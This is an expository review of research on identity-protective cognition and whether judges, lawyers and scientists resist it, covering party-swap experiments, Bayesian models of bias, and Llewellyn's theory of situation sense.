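# Whether professional judges and domain experts resist identity-protective cognition

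## What identity-protective cognition is and how to test for it

Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to assess evidence, arguments and rules in ways that protect a group they belong to, or their standing in it. Researchers have studied it mostly in the general public, and mostly on subjects that divide Americans politically, such as climate change, gun control and abortion. Two separate questions are whether trained professionals such as judges, scientists and physicians are less prone to it, and whether any resistance they have extends beyond the work they trained for.

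The answer matters to courts because a judge is supposed to rule the same way whoever the parties are. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), which also reports an experiment on sitting judges, cites polls in which about three-quarters of the American public believe that judges decide on their personal political views. The answer also matters for expert panels, because if scientists' loyalties skew how they read data on a contested risk, the best evidence a government can get is less reliable than it seems. Kahan (2016) discusses this possibility in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*. The question now also concerns people who judge arguments made by AI systems, as in AI debate, an oversight method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who could not easily find the answer alone.

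Much of the vocabulary comes from Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, and his collaborators in the Cultural Cognition Project.

### Reasoning toward a goal other than accuracy

Motivated reasoning means fitting one's assessment of information to a goal other than accuracy, usually without noticing. The goal may be private, such as keeping a good opinion of oneself or excusing a selfish act. In identity-protective cognition, the goal is to protect one's group or one's place in it. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argues that this can be rational for the individual. One voter's mistake about the climate won't change the climate or the law, but taking a side that friends and colleagues oppose may do that voter considerable harm.

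It is easy to confuse this with confirmation bias, the habit of crediting whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Kahan uses Bayes' theorem to separate them. A person starts with some odds that a claim is true, judges how much more consistent a new piece of evidence is with the claim than with its rival (the likelihood ratio), and multiplies:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Under Bayes' theorem, someone who puts the odds of a claim at 2 to 1 and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move to 6 to 1. The theorem does not determine the likelihood ratio, so bias can affect the value a person assigns to it. A person with confirmation bias bases the ratio on her prior belief, while a person engaged in identity-protective cognition bases it on how accepting the evidence would affect her fit with her group. The two look the same to an observer because group loyalty probably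 shaped the prior belief as well.

Identity-protective cognition and confirmation bias predict different results when an experimenter changes what a piece of evidence means for a group. In one study that Kahan describes, people with pro-market views, who lean toward climate scepticism, rated evidence of global warming as much stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological remedy that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People with anti-market views found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter limits. The reading did not change either group's prior beliefs about the climate, so confirmation bias does not predict the shift.

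### One film, two protests

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues based the design of *They Saw a Protest* (2012) on a 1950s study of a football game. Psychologists had asked students from two Ivy League colleges to evaluate disputed penalty calls in a filmed match between their schools. According to the 2012 paper's introduction, the students were much more likely to find error in the penalties against their own team. The 2012 study replaced the match with a political demonstration and the students with mock jurors.

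The jurors were about 200 American adults from a demographically varied panel, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity* (2015). They heard that protesters were suing the police for breaking up a demonstration. The police claimed the protesters had threatened bystanders and kept them out of a building, while the protesters claimed they had only chanted and argued. Each juror watched a film of the event, reported what had happened in it, and decided whether the protesters had broken a law against obstructing, intimidating or threatening people entering or leaving a building.

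Half the jurors thought they were watching opponents of abortion protest outside an abortion clinic. The other half thought they were watching students outside a campus recruitment centre protest against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then barred openly gay and lesbian people from the military. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, noted that the two versions of the film were identical except for edits that changed the cause. Suitable footage was hard to find because the people who attend these two kinds of protest tend to look very different. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, the researchers used scenes from 90 minutes of footage of a demonstration in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a visit by the anti-gay Westboro church had drawn many counter-demonstrators. In a pretest, judges and lawyers believed whichever description of the protest they were given.

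The researchers used cultural worldviews as a measure of group outlook to predict what each person would see. They measured these worldviews on two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. FIRE's *Study Shows that Ideology Affects Perception of Whether Speech Is Threatening*, a summary by an American free-speech organisation, describes egalitarians as people who reject traditional social ranks, and individualists as people who reject the imposition of communal norms. Together, the scales give four outlooks: hierarchical individualist, hierarchical communitarian, egalitarian individualist and egalitarian communitarian. The researchers expected egalitarian individualists to judge the anti-abortion protesters harshly and the recruitment-centre protesters leniently, and hierarchical communitarians to do the reverse.

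That is roughly what happened. The table gives the share of each group who said that the protesters had blocked pedestrians.

| Outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | 35 points |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | 21 points |
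| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | 21 points |

People's answers about a plain physical fact depended on both their outlook and which protest they thought they were watching. Their answers about whether the protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces followed a similar pattern. This is a problem for free-speech law because American courts let the state punish obstruction and threats but not offensive ideas, and these jurors tended to find obstruction when the protesters' idea offended them.

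The individual percentages are rough, because dividing 200 people among four outlooks and two versions leaves only about 25 per group, even if the outlooks were evenly represented. It is also hard to tell what jurors saw from what they were willing to say. A juror who sympathised with the protesters might answer "they weren't blocking anyone" and mean that no harm was done. The difference hardly matters to a litigant, who is harmed just as much by a slanted finding of fact in either case.

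Kahan regards party, ideology, religion and worldview as imperfect proxies for a shared disposition that nobody observes directly. He thinks researchers should use whichever proxy best predicts the effects of identity-protective cognition.

### Why a correlation between ideology and rulings does not prove bias

Political scientists and economists have compared thousands of actual rulings with measures of judges' ideology, such as the party of the president who appointed them. They label each ruling by who won, so a victory for the prosecution counts as conservative and a victory for a union counts as liberal. These measures of ideology tend to explain a statistically significant part of the variation in rulings.

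Kahan and colleagues give two reasons not to read this as bias. One is that litigated cases are disproportionately the uncertain ones, because parties seldom pursue a case they are sure to lose. Suppose judges of every ideology would agree on 9,999 disputes in 10,000, and the parties know this and settle those disputes. A study of the disputes that remain would then grossly overstate the role of ideology in judging. The missing cases might also conceal bias, if people stay out of court because they can predict a judge's politics, and nobody knows what share of cases is missing for each reason.

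The other reason is that the labels also count the value judgments that law often requires. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids "restraint of trade", and no judge can apply those words without some idea of what the statute is for. Justice William O. Douglas thought it should keep economic power dispersed. Robert Bork, a professor and later a judge, thought it should serve the welfare of consumers. Each view matched its holder's politics, and a regression would count the match as ideology. Yet both men were answering a question that anyone applying the statute must answer. Values of this kind are intrinsic to the legal question, meaning that judges properly rely on them to answer it.

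A judge who decided an antitrust case by the litigants' religion, or by how the ruling would affect a presidential candidate, would be relying on extrinsic values, meaning values that should have no bearing on the question. A coding scheme that records only who won cannot distinguish the influence of such values from an honest difference in legal philosophy.

Kahan and colleagues define valid legal reasoning from the perspective that American lawyers and judges share, which will not reassure a critic who thinks that this perspective is itself political. Still, an experiment needs only a clear case, and almost anyone would agree that the litigants' religion should not affect a judge's decision.

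### How a party-swap experiment works

If Democrats and Republicans end up further apart after an experiment shows them a study on global warming, that does not prove that either group was biased. Kahan illustrates this with hypothetical subjects who all give the study the same weight, a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne, a Democrat, starts at odds of 0.5 to 1 that humans are the main cause of warming, moves to 1.5 to 1, and so changes her mind. Rita, a Republican, starts at 0.01 to 1, moves to 0.03 to 1, and remains a firm disbeliever. Two other Republicans had read the study before the experiment and do not move. The share of believers rises among Democrats and stays flat among Republicans, so the parties polarise although nobody was biased.

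A party-swap experiment avoids the problem by holding the question still and changing only the identity of the people involved. It runs like this:

1. The researchers measure each participant's group outlook, for instance on the two worldview scales.
2. They write one problem with one body of evidence, and choose a detail that should make no difference to the answer but that matters to the groups, such as the cause for which a crowd is protesting.
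3. They produce two versions that differ only in this detail and assign each participant to one of them. Nobody sees both, so nobody can adjust the second answer to look consistent with the first.
4. They compare people of the same outlook across the two versions. If these people answer differently, the swapped detail has changed the weight they gave to the same evidence.
5. They check the direction. Identity-protective cognition predicts that opposed groups will shift in opposite directions, each toward the result that favours its own side.

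This design also deals with the problem of Douglas and Bork. Two judges with different theories of a statute may disagree in both versions of a case, but only a change in their disagreement when the parties change is evidence of extrinsic bias. The swapped detail must be truly irrelevant, however. If a fair-minded person could think it bears on the answer, a shift might reflect reasoning about the question rather than loyalty to a group.

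Kahan accepts an unrepresentative sample only if it includes people with the identities at stake and those people are typical of the population the researcher wants to understand. A party-swap experiment on the general public is therefore good evidence about jurors but weak evidence about judges.

### Why intelligence is not an obvious cure

Psychologists trace many errors of judgment to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower, more effortful thinking can correct. If identity-protective cognition were this kind of error, people who think harder should show less of it. Judges and scientists, who are generally good at careful reasoning, might then be protected from it.

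Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, tested this on 1,750 American adults. They took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems on which the intuitive answer is wrong. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Only 13% correctly answered that the ball costs five cents. Kahan told some participants that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and told others that sceptics do. Participants then rated how well the test measures whether someone is reflective and open-minded. People on both sides rated the test more favourably when told that their own side scored higher. The highest scorers did this most, and liberals and conservatives did it equally.

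Kahan describes a similar pattern for numeracy in an experiment where people interpreted data on whether gun-control laws work. Highly numerate people interpreted the data more accurately than others when the correct reading suited their politics, but were more likely than others to reject that reading when it didn't. In surveys on climate change and gun control, political gaps are likewise widest among people with the highest reasoning scores. This makes sense if people are reasoning to agree with their group, since skilled reasoners have more ways to explain away unwelcome facts. Researchers dispute how strong the finding is.

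People's incentive to be accurate may matter more than their skill. When the political scientists Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood offered money for correct answers in a gun-control task of this kind, highly numerate participants gave fewer politically slanted ones. John Bullock's team also paid for correct answers, to quiz questions, and inferred that some of the disagreement partisans express in surveys is insincere. Kahan objects that nobody pays citizens to be right about global warming, so the unpaid answers are closer to ordinary life. He also distrusts the samples of online workers that both teams used. But he grants that people have other roles, including professional ones, in which being wrong about the facts would defeat their own purposes.

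Experts might therefore be more prone to identity-protective cognition than the public, because they have the reasoning skills that seem to make it worse, or less prone, because they have training and a professional interest in getting their own subject right. Kahan considers the two inferences equally logical. The studies of analytic skill cannot be used to decide between them, because their general-public samples included too few scientists to show whether being one makes a difference.

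## The first studies of scientists, law students and judges, 1993 to 2013

Long before anyone ran a party-swap experiment on judges, most political scientists believed that judges try to write their political values into law. Epstein and Knight (2013) wrote in *Reconsidering Judicial Preferences* that this view was uncontroversial in the discipline and that suggesting otherwise was "near heresy". They argued that judges have other goals besides politics, and that politics may not be the main one for many judges. The consensus drew on statistical studies of judges' votes. Most such studies cover the Supreme Court and the highest state courts, as Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) note in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*.

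The matter was less settled among lawyers. *Legal Reasoning*, a 2012 survey of the psychology of the subject, describes two opposed views. The traditional view is that judges reason systematically and logically, in a way that only people with legal training can. The Legal Realists, a school of American legal thinkers, held that judges reach a conclusion first and justify it afterwards, and are prone to the same errors as everyone else.

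Neither side had much experimental evidence about trained people, but psychologists did have evidence about people in general. In research on the death penalty, for example, supporters and opponents each found the arguments for their own position more convincing. Edwards and Smith (1996) call this the prior belief effect, and note that it can drive the two groups further apart. One proposed explanation is that people accept arguments they agree with at face value and examine those they disagree with closely. Scientists examine evidence closely for a living, so they were a natural group to test.

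### Scientists and unwelcome findings

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports a laboratory experiment with 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences and an experimental survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue. In both studies, participants judged the quality of research reports, some of which agreed with what they already believed and some of which did not.

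Both groups gave higher ratings to the reports that matched their beliefs, which Koehler called an agreement effect. Among the graduate students, the effect was larger in those who held their beliefs more strongly.

This result is awkward for anyone who hopes that expertise protects against bias, because Koehler asked scientists to judge the quality of research, which is part of their job. Whether the scientists did anything wrong is a separate question. MacCoun (1998) observes that to call a researcher biased is to accuse them of breaking a norm, and cites the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of universalism, which requires scientists to judge claims by impersonal criteria. A scientist who marks down a report because its conclusion surprises her may or may not be breaking that norm, depending on how she uses her surprise.

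### When an agreement effect is bias

Unbiased reasoning would produce some disagreement about a study's quality. If a bathroom scale shows that an adult weighs nine kilos, it is sensible to conclude that the scale is broken. Likewise, a result that conflicts with a great deal of earlier evidence is some reason to suspect the study.

Suppose two scientists who differ only in their prior beliefs read a report that a drug works. Before reading it, one gave the drug a 90% chance of working and the other gave it a 10% chance. Both think that the study has an even chance of being sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that a flawed one gets it right half the time.

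The believer expects a sound study to report success 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a flawed one to do so 50% of the time. A report of success therefore raises her estimate that the study is sound:

0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.50) = 62%

The doubter expects a sound study to report success only 18% of the time, so the same report lowers his estimate:

0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.50) = 26%

These two people would show a large agreement effect in a study like Koehler's, though neither has reasoned badly. If their starting beliefs had been milder, at 60% and 40%, their estimates would have been 54% and 46%. So unbiased readers would also show a larger effect when their beliefs were strong, as Koehler found.

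Bias enters at the next step, when the readers decide what to conclude about the drug from the report. A study with an even chance of being sound has a 70% chance of reporting success if the drug works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 70 to 30, or about 2.3, for both readers, so the doubter should move from 10% to about 21% and the believer from 90% to about 95%.

If each reader instead revises their estimate of the study's quality and then uses the revised estimate to decide how much weight the result deserves, they count their prior belief twice.

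| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the drug works, before reading | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after reading | 62% | 26% |
| Correct likelihood ratio | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Likelihood ratio after counting the prior belief twice | 3.0 | 1.5 |

This is confirmation bias, and it explains how people can polarise over mixed evidence. If these two readers saw one report of success and one equally good report of failure, correct reasoning would leave their beliefs unchanged. Double counting instead makes the believer more confident that the drug works and the doubter more confident that it doesn't.

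Selective scrutiny can have the same result. Most studies have faults, and a reader who looks for them only in unwelcome studies will miss the faults in the others. It is still reasonable to spend more time checking a surprising study than an expected one.

When scientists give higher quality ratings to reports they agree with, the effect could therefore reflect good reasoning, confirmation bias or identity-protective cognition. Identity-protective cognition is especially hard to isolate because, as Kahan (2016) notes, group loyalty can also shape the prior belief. Scientists in a controversy may well have friends and reputations on their own side. Their beliefs and loyalties would then favour the same reports, so comparing their ratings of reports they agree and disagree with cannot separate the two influences.

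Koehler's studies are evidence that scientists let a study's conclusion affect how they assess its methods, but they don't establish that scientists do this to protect their groups.

### Judges, law students and the death penalty

Courts often ignore social science relevant to their cases. One theory is that judges ignore research because it contradicts their political and social beliefs. Richard Redding and N. Dickon Reppucci tested this theory in *Effects of Lawyers' Socio-Political Attitudes* (1999), using the death penalty as the example.

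The participants were law students and state court judges. Each read short summaries of two death penalty cases that the US Supreme Court had decided, and descriptions of the social science in the Court's opinions. The researchers altered this evidence so that some participants read a version that supported the death penalty and others read a version that went against it. Participants then rated how relevant the evidence was to the case, whether a court should admit it, and whether it should settle the outcome (its "dispositive weight"). Afterwards they answered questions about their own views on the death penalty, science and politics.

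A ruling on admissibility decides only whether a court will consider a piece of evidence. Judges make such rulings routinely, under rules that are supposed to apply regardless of which side the evidence helps. Giving evidence dispositive weight in a constitutional case is a much larger step, because the judge must also decide what the constitution requires and why this evidence answers the question.

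According to Kahan and colleagues' summary, both students' and judges' prior opinions and political outlooks were correlated with whether they would treat the deterrence studies as decisive on the death penalty's constitutionality. The same factors influenced the students' decisions about whether the studies were admissible, but not the judges' decisions.

Redding and Reppucci's own summary differs from this on politics. They report that, in the case where the Court had used social science to make new law generally, participants rated the evidence more highly when it matched their own beliefs. But they found no relationship between participants' political views and their ratings. If that is right, participants divided over the death penalty itself, and the study found something closer to Koehler's agreement effect than to a split between political camps, though an opinion on the death penalty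 can sometimes be a sign of belonging to a group.

A background in science did not reduce or explain the effect, so general scientific knowledge did not protect these lawyers when they assessed research for a legal purpose.

The judges' answers on admissibility are the first hint in this literature that professional training might protect people from bias within their own work. They are only a hint, because judges who disliked a study could admit it and then disregard it. Finding no effect among the judges also means little unless the sample was big enough to detect one as large as the students'.

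Kahan and colleagues, who regard the study as well done, raise two objections to treating its other result as proof of bias.

One alternative explanation is what participants already knew. A judge who doesn't change his mind after reading contrary evidence may be resisting it. He may also have seen equally good studies before, or he may accept that the new study is strong and still think the rest of the evidence outweighs it. Changing the direction of the evidence doesn't solve this problem, because to someone who has read ten studies that found no deterrent effect, an eleventh is more of the same, while a study that finds a large effect is an outlier. Only something like a party-swap experiment could rule out such explanations.

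The other objection is that the question itself involves values. Whether the death penalty is constitutional depends not only on whether it deters murder but also on what punishment is for and what makes it cruel. These values are part of the legal question, but they are likely to vary with political outlook.

Such values could produce the pattern in the results without any bias. A judge might believe that the state may execute people only if doing so saves lives, and have grave doubts about the cruelty of executions even then. Good evidence that executions don't deter would settle the question for her, but good evidence that they do would not resolve those doubts. Another judge, who believes that murderers deserve to die, might treat proof of deterrence as decisive but be untroubled by proof of its absence, because deterrence was never his main reason. Both judges would give more weight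 to evidence on their own side while applying a consistent theory of punishment.

That defence is harder to make for admissibility, because a judge's theory of punishment gives her no obvious reason to admit a study that finds a deterrent effect and exclude an equally good one that doesn't. The students' answers on admissibility are therefore better evidence of bias than either group's answers on constitutionality. Admissibility is also the question on which the judges and students differed.

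### Legal training and the perception of precedent

Lawyers in common-law countries argue from precedent by finding an earlier case that resembles their own and asking the court to decide theirs the same way. The argument depends heavily on whether the judge finds the cases similar. If her politics influence that judgment, she could believe she is following precedent faithfully and still reach the result she prefers.

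Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, tested this idea in two experiments. Undergraduates took part in both, and law students only in the second. Participants read a mock newspaper article that described a dispute over unlawful discrimination (the target case) and an earlier case cited as precedent (the source case). They then judged how analogous the two cases were.

In both experiments, people were more likely to see the earlier case as analogous if its outcome supported the policy they favoured in the new dispute. Braman and Nelson had predicted that this effect would be most apparent when the cases were moderately similar on objective dimensions, and it was. The prediction makes sense because there is little room for disagreement when cases are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. Many litigated cases are presumably moderately similar to earlier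 ones, since parties have a reason to settle when a precedent clearly does or doesn't apply.

The law students saw the cases somewhat differently from the undergraduates, but their legal training did not appear to reduce the effect. Kahan and colleagues list this finding among those that scholars have used to argue that judges are politically biased. Braman suggested in a 2009 book that even judges who believe they are objective tend to find congenial authorities more convincing.

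An obvious objection is that the participants were students. Schauer and Spellman argue in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* that analogical reasoning begins with perceiving a similarity, and that what a person perceives depends on her knowledge, experience and training. A chess master and a beginner looking at the same board notice different things. If lawyers acquire this kind of perception slowly, as Karl Llewellyn's idea of situation sense implies, then students are the wrong people to test for it, because they have learned some law but have had little practice using it.

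Kahan and colleagues also object to the materials. The dispute set the legal principle of free speech against that of protection from discrimination, and the researchers varied the legal authorities on how to reconcile them. Two cases are legally alike if they share the features that matter, and which features matter depends partly on how much weight one gives each principle. Someone who thinks free speech should usually prevail might sincerely see a precedent in its favour as the closer match. The values involved would then be part of the question itself, as they were in the dispute between Douglas and Bork over antitrust law.

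This objection has some force but does not explain everything. Whether two disputes are similar seems at first sight to be a separate question from who ought to win. Someone who finds a precedent less similar after learning that it was won by the side she thinks should have lost has let her view of who ought to win affect her judgment of similarity. A sceptic about judges could reasonably regard that as the habit the Legal Realists described.

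### Why students could not stand in for judges

By 2013, researchers had found that scientists favour studies that agree with their views, that judges do something similar on a constitutional question that involves their values, and that law students interpret precedents in line with their policy views. A growing number of experiments had also found that group loyalties affect how people decide legal questions, including what counts as consent in a rape case and whether a battered woman who killed her husband had acted in self-defence. But the participants in these experiments were members of the public or students.

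Kahan and colleagues object to inferring that judges probably share students' widespread tendency toward identity-protective cognition just because judges are human too. They say this inference assumes what it is supposed to prove.

Their argument starts from the fact that legal rules already guard against this bias in ordinary people. Rules of evidence bar lawyers from attacking a witness's credibility on the basis of religion, and restrict evidence of a person's bad character, because such material might turn jurors against someone for the wrong reasons. When a statute disadvantages certain groups, courts apply strict scrutiny, a demanding constitutional test meant in part to expose hidden hostility among legislators. One of the main purposes of legal training is to prepare people to administer these safeguards fairly.

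An experiment on people who haven't had that training cannot settle the dispute over whether it works. Law students are a less extreme case, but the same problem applies to them, and Redding and Reppucci had already found one task on which students and judges differed.

The argument does not show that judges are impartial, because a profession can aim at fairness and fail to achieve it. Kahan and colleagues grant that judges quite plausibly share the public's bias. They add that public suspicion of judges is poor evidence of that bias, since people who read evidence in their group's favour will tend to see bias even in fair rulings that go against them.

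Judges also cannot establish by introspection whether they resist identity-protective cognition. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote in 2008 that judges rely on cultural cognition, Kahan's term for the influence of group values on beliefs about facts, when they assess empirical claims. Kahan and colleagues do not count this as evidence, arguing that people cannot reliably detect unconscious bias in themselves or, by casual observation, in others. The same objection applies to the many judges who say that politics plays no part in their rulings.

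In *Motivated Cognition in Legal Judgments* (2013), the legal scholar Avani Mehta Sood reviewed experimental research on how the outcomes that legal decision makers prefer can drive their judgments without their noticing. One gap she identified was the lack of research on judges, and she called for "more targeted and systematic experiments" on their motivated cognition. Researchers had by then tested judges for other errors, such as hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was predictable once it has happened. But when Kahan and colleagues surveyed the field for their 2016 article, they found no valid experiment that had tested judges for identity-protective cognition.

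## Situation sense: why training might protect, and only in its own domain

The 2016 experiment that filled this gap tested the theory that legal training directs a judge's attention to the legally relevant features of a case, so group loyalty has little influence on the decision. It also implies that judges lack this protection when they think about anything other than law. Kahan and colleagues drew the theory from Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor and Legal Realist, and Howard Margolis, a social scientist who studied why experts and the public disagree about risk.

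### Llewellyn's puzzle

Llewellyn believed that lawyers had never been able to deduce the answers to difficult cases from the rules, and never would be. Convention requires judges to write their opinions as if they had. Yet he found the outcomes of legal disputes "predictable to a truly amazing degree". If the rules do not settle difficult cases, something else must explain why lawyers so often agree about them.

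His explanation, in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), was situation sense. Through training and practice, lawyers and judges learn to recognise recurring types of dispute, each of which suggests its own proper resolution. Suppose a lease forbids tenants to "alter the exterior" of a building, and a tenant ties a campaign banner to her balcony. A dictionary will not settle whether she has broken the lease. An experienced lawyer will recognise a familiar dispute over how far a clause applies beyond its obvious purpose, and will ask whether the banner damages the building and how easily the tenant can take it down.

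Llewellyn thought that lawyers use formal legal argument to help a judge recognise what type of case she has in front of her. In his account, a lawyer usually wins an appeal by getting the court to see the right rule and how it bears on the case, rather than by using logic to force the conclusion.

Some scholars who find ideology in judges' votes call themselves New Legal Realists and claim to be refining Llewellyn's ideas. Kahan and colleagues think these scholars misread him. Llewellyn disagreed with other Realists, notably Jerome Frank, and argued that judges tend to reach the same rulings because they notice the same things in recurring situations. But his observation about predictability covers legal disputes in general, and lawyers could agree about most of those while still splitting along group lines over the few that involve abortion or immigration.

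### Expert judgment as pattern recognition

Margolis gave a similar account of experts in general. He argued that their judgment depends on pattern recognition, the rapid and mostly unconscious matching of what a person sees with prototypes (typical cases) stored in memory. Everyone does this when recognising a face or reading an emotion, but experts also do it with things most people seldom encounter, such as financial records or aerial photographs.

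Chess is the classic example. Strong players rely more on recognising that a position resembles others that turned out well than on calculating more moves ahead than their opponents. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites an estimate that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire. Mediocre players often do not consider the best moves, so careful analysis cannot help them find those moves.

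Medical diagnosis shows how perception and analysis work together. A doctor has to reason deliberately about what the symptoms and test results imply. But she must first decide which tests to order, and to choose sensibly she needs the symptoms to bring a few plausible diseases to mind. If the right disease doesn't occur to her, she will probably never collect the evidence that would reveal it.

Margolis thought that intuitive perception and deliberate analysis depend on each other, so analysis does more than correct faulty intuition. An expert uses perception to pick out what deserves analysis, and she gradually improves her perception by analysing past successes and failures. A doctor who works out why she missed a diagnosis should recognise the disease sooner next time.

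He used this account to explain public conflicts over environmental risk. Experts have prototypes that draw their attention to the features of a risk that matter. Laypeople lack these prototypes and are more prone to error, but they do have prototypes of what expert judgment looks like, which usually help them work out whom to believe. Kahan and colleagues add that this ability can fail when a position on a risk comes to signal group membership.

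### How trained perception could block bias

Under the proposed explanation, years of training and practice protect a judge by giving her prototypes that link each type of case to the features that should decide it. When she reads a new case, she recognises its type and focuses on those features. The parties' politics and religion are not among them, so they do not affect how she reads the rule.

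In the balcony case, a neighbour who dislikes the candidate may find it natural to call the banner an alteration. A judge who dislikes the candidate can read the name on the banner too, but she is asking whether the banner damages the building, and the name doesn't help her answer that. So she doesn't need to notice her own bias and suppress it.

The theory of situation sense predicts that judges will mostly agree, that their remaining disagreements will not follow their cultural worldviews, and that judges who disagree will recognise each other's reasons as legal ones. For example, one judge may read leases strictly and another loosely. Kahan and colleagues do not claim that situation sense makes judges unanimous, and they call that idea closer to a caricature.

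The evidence from chess and medicine supports only part of this chain. It shows that trained people notice more of what matters, but chess positions rarely give players a reason to favour their political group. A judge might notice every relevant feature of a case, find that they point both ways, and then lean toward the litigant she likes. Whether trained attention also keeps irrelevant details from influencing her is a separate empirical question.

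The theory gives no reason to expect protection where an expert has no prototypes. A judge who reads about climate change has no earlier cases from which to recognize which features of the evidence matter, so her group's position can influence her as it influences anyone else. Kahan and colleagues cite the management scholars Erik Dane and Michael Pratt, who similarly warn that patterns that serve a manager well at the office may mislead him at home.

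### Judges' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test

A simpler explanation for any resistance would be that judges are unusually good at analytical thinking. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Kahan later used with the public. According to Kahan and colleagues, the 250 or so state judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, compared with about 0.65 in the general population. That score would put a person between the 75th and 90th percentiles.

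If high scores go with more identity-protective cognition among judges, as they did in Kahan's 2013 study of the public, judges should be more biased than laypeople. Any resistance they show would then have to come from something other than analytic skill. This inference depends on that disputed finding, and it treats judges as a uniform group. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges*, a news report on the test, 15% of the judges answered all three problems correctly and 31% got all three wrong.

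Guthrie and colleagues instead concluded that judges rely mainly on intuition and only sometimes override it, and that intuition is more likely than deliberation to lead them astray. They therefore want courts to encourage deliberation, for instance by giving judges more time and having them write more opinions. Their experiments covered errors such as hindsight bias and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it.

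The finding by Guthrie and colleagues that judges are prone to anchoring and hindsight bias seems to conflict with a theory in which trained intuition is the safeguard. Kahan and colleagues answer that these biases come from relying too much on quick thinking, whereas identity-protective cognition does not, so evidence about them is of little use in assessing it. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but some of the errors Guthrie and colleagues studied occurred in legal contexts, so legal training evidently does not protect judges from every kind of bias in their own work.

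### Four rival predictions

Kahan and colleagues compared their theory with three alternatives. They planned to give judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public both legal problems, in the form of party-swap experiments, and questions about contested risks such as climate change. The table shows who should resist identity-protective cognition under each hypothesis, and on which kind of task.

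| Hypothesis | Judges | Lawyers | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal vulnerability | No resistance on either task | No resistance on either task | No resistance on either task |
| General immunity | Resist on both tasks | Resist on both tasks | May resist partly on both tasks |
| Domain-specific immunity | Resist on legal problems only | Resist on legal problems only | May resist partly on legal problems only |
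| Acquired neutrality | Resist on legal problems, and possibly on risks too | No resistance on either task | No resistance on either task |

Universal vulnerability treats legal training as irrelevant, so a judge should favour her own side about as much as a layperson does.

The general immunity hypothesis is that legal training strengthens critical thinking enough to protect people from identity-protective cognition on any subject. Kahan and colleagues wrote that such a result would be "shocking", given the evidence on analytic skill. Judges and lawyers should do well on the legal problems under both this hypothesis and domain-specific immunity, so the questions about risk distinguish the two.

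The acquired neutrality hypothesis is that judges resist identity-protective cognition because they have a habit of impartiality. Judges practise putting their preferences aside every working day, whereas lawyers argue for whichever side hires them. If this habit explains the resistance, only judges should show it, but if situation sense explains it, lawyers should too, because they have the same training and much of the same experience. The habit might extend to every subject or operate only when a judge is deciding cases, so the hypothesis has two versions.

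Kahan and colleagues suggest that students, who have only partly acquired situation sense, would show less of the bias than the public. This prediction is loose, because almost any result between the public's and the lawyers' would fit it. The stricter tests are therefore whether lawyers resist the bias on legal problems and whether anyone resists it when judging risks. The results fitted domain-specific immunity best.

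### Whether law is a good place to learn from experience

Experience does not always produce reliable intuition. Kahneman and Klein approached expert intuition from opposing perspectives. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Other researchers in his tradition found that nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how.

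As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but his assessments proved almost worthless when compared with the training school's records. He and Amos Tversky later found that methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose poor sample sizes for experiments when they relied on intuition. They were working in their own field and knew the rules they failed to apply.

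The two psychologists agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment predictable enough to contain real patterns and an opportunity to learn them. Learning them usually requires prompt, clear feedback. They also concluded that a person's sense of being right is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in making decisions emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

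If Llewellyn was right about how predictable legal outcomes are, law has the necessary patterns. But the right answer to a legal question depends largely on what trained lawyers accept as valid reasoning, whereas a fire spreads the same way whatever firefighters believe. A lawyer who learns to anticipate judges learns something real about the law, but also learns any bias the judges share.

Scarce feedback is a greater problem, at least for trial judges. Guthrie and colleagues cite figures on the federal district courts suggesting that about a fifth of cases go to appeal and that appeal courts reverse about 16% of those, or roughly 3% of all cases. A judge learns little from having a ruling upheld, because on many questions an appeal court must uphold a ruling unless it is clearly wrong. Judges can also learn from lawyers' arguments and other judges' opinions. But a trial judge who routinely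 favoured one kind of litigant in close cases might go years without being corrected.

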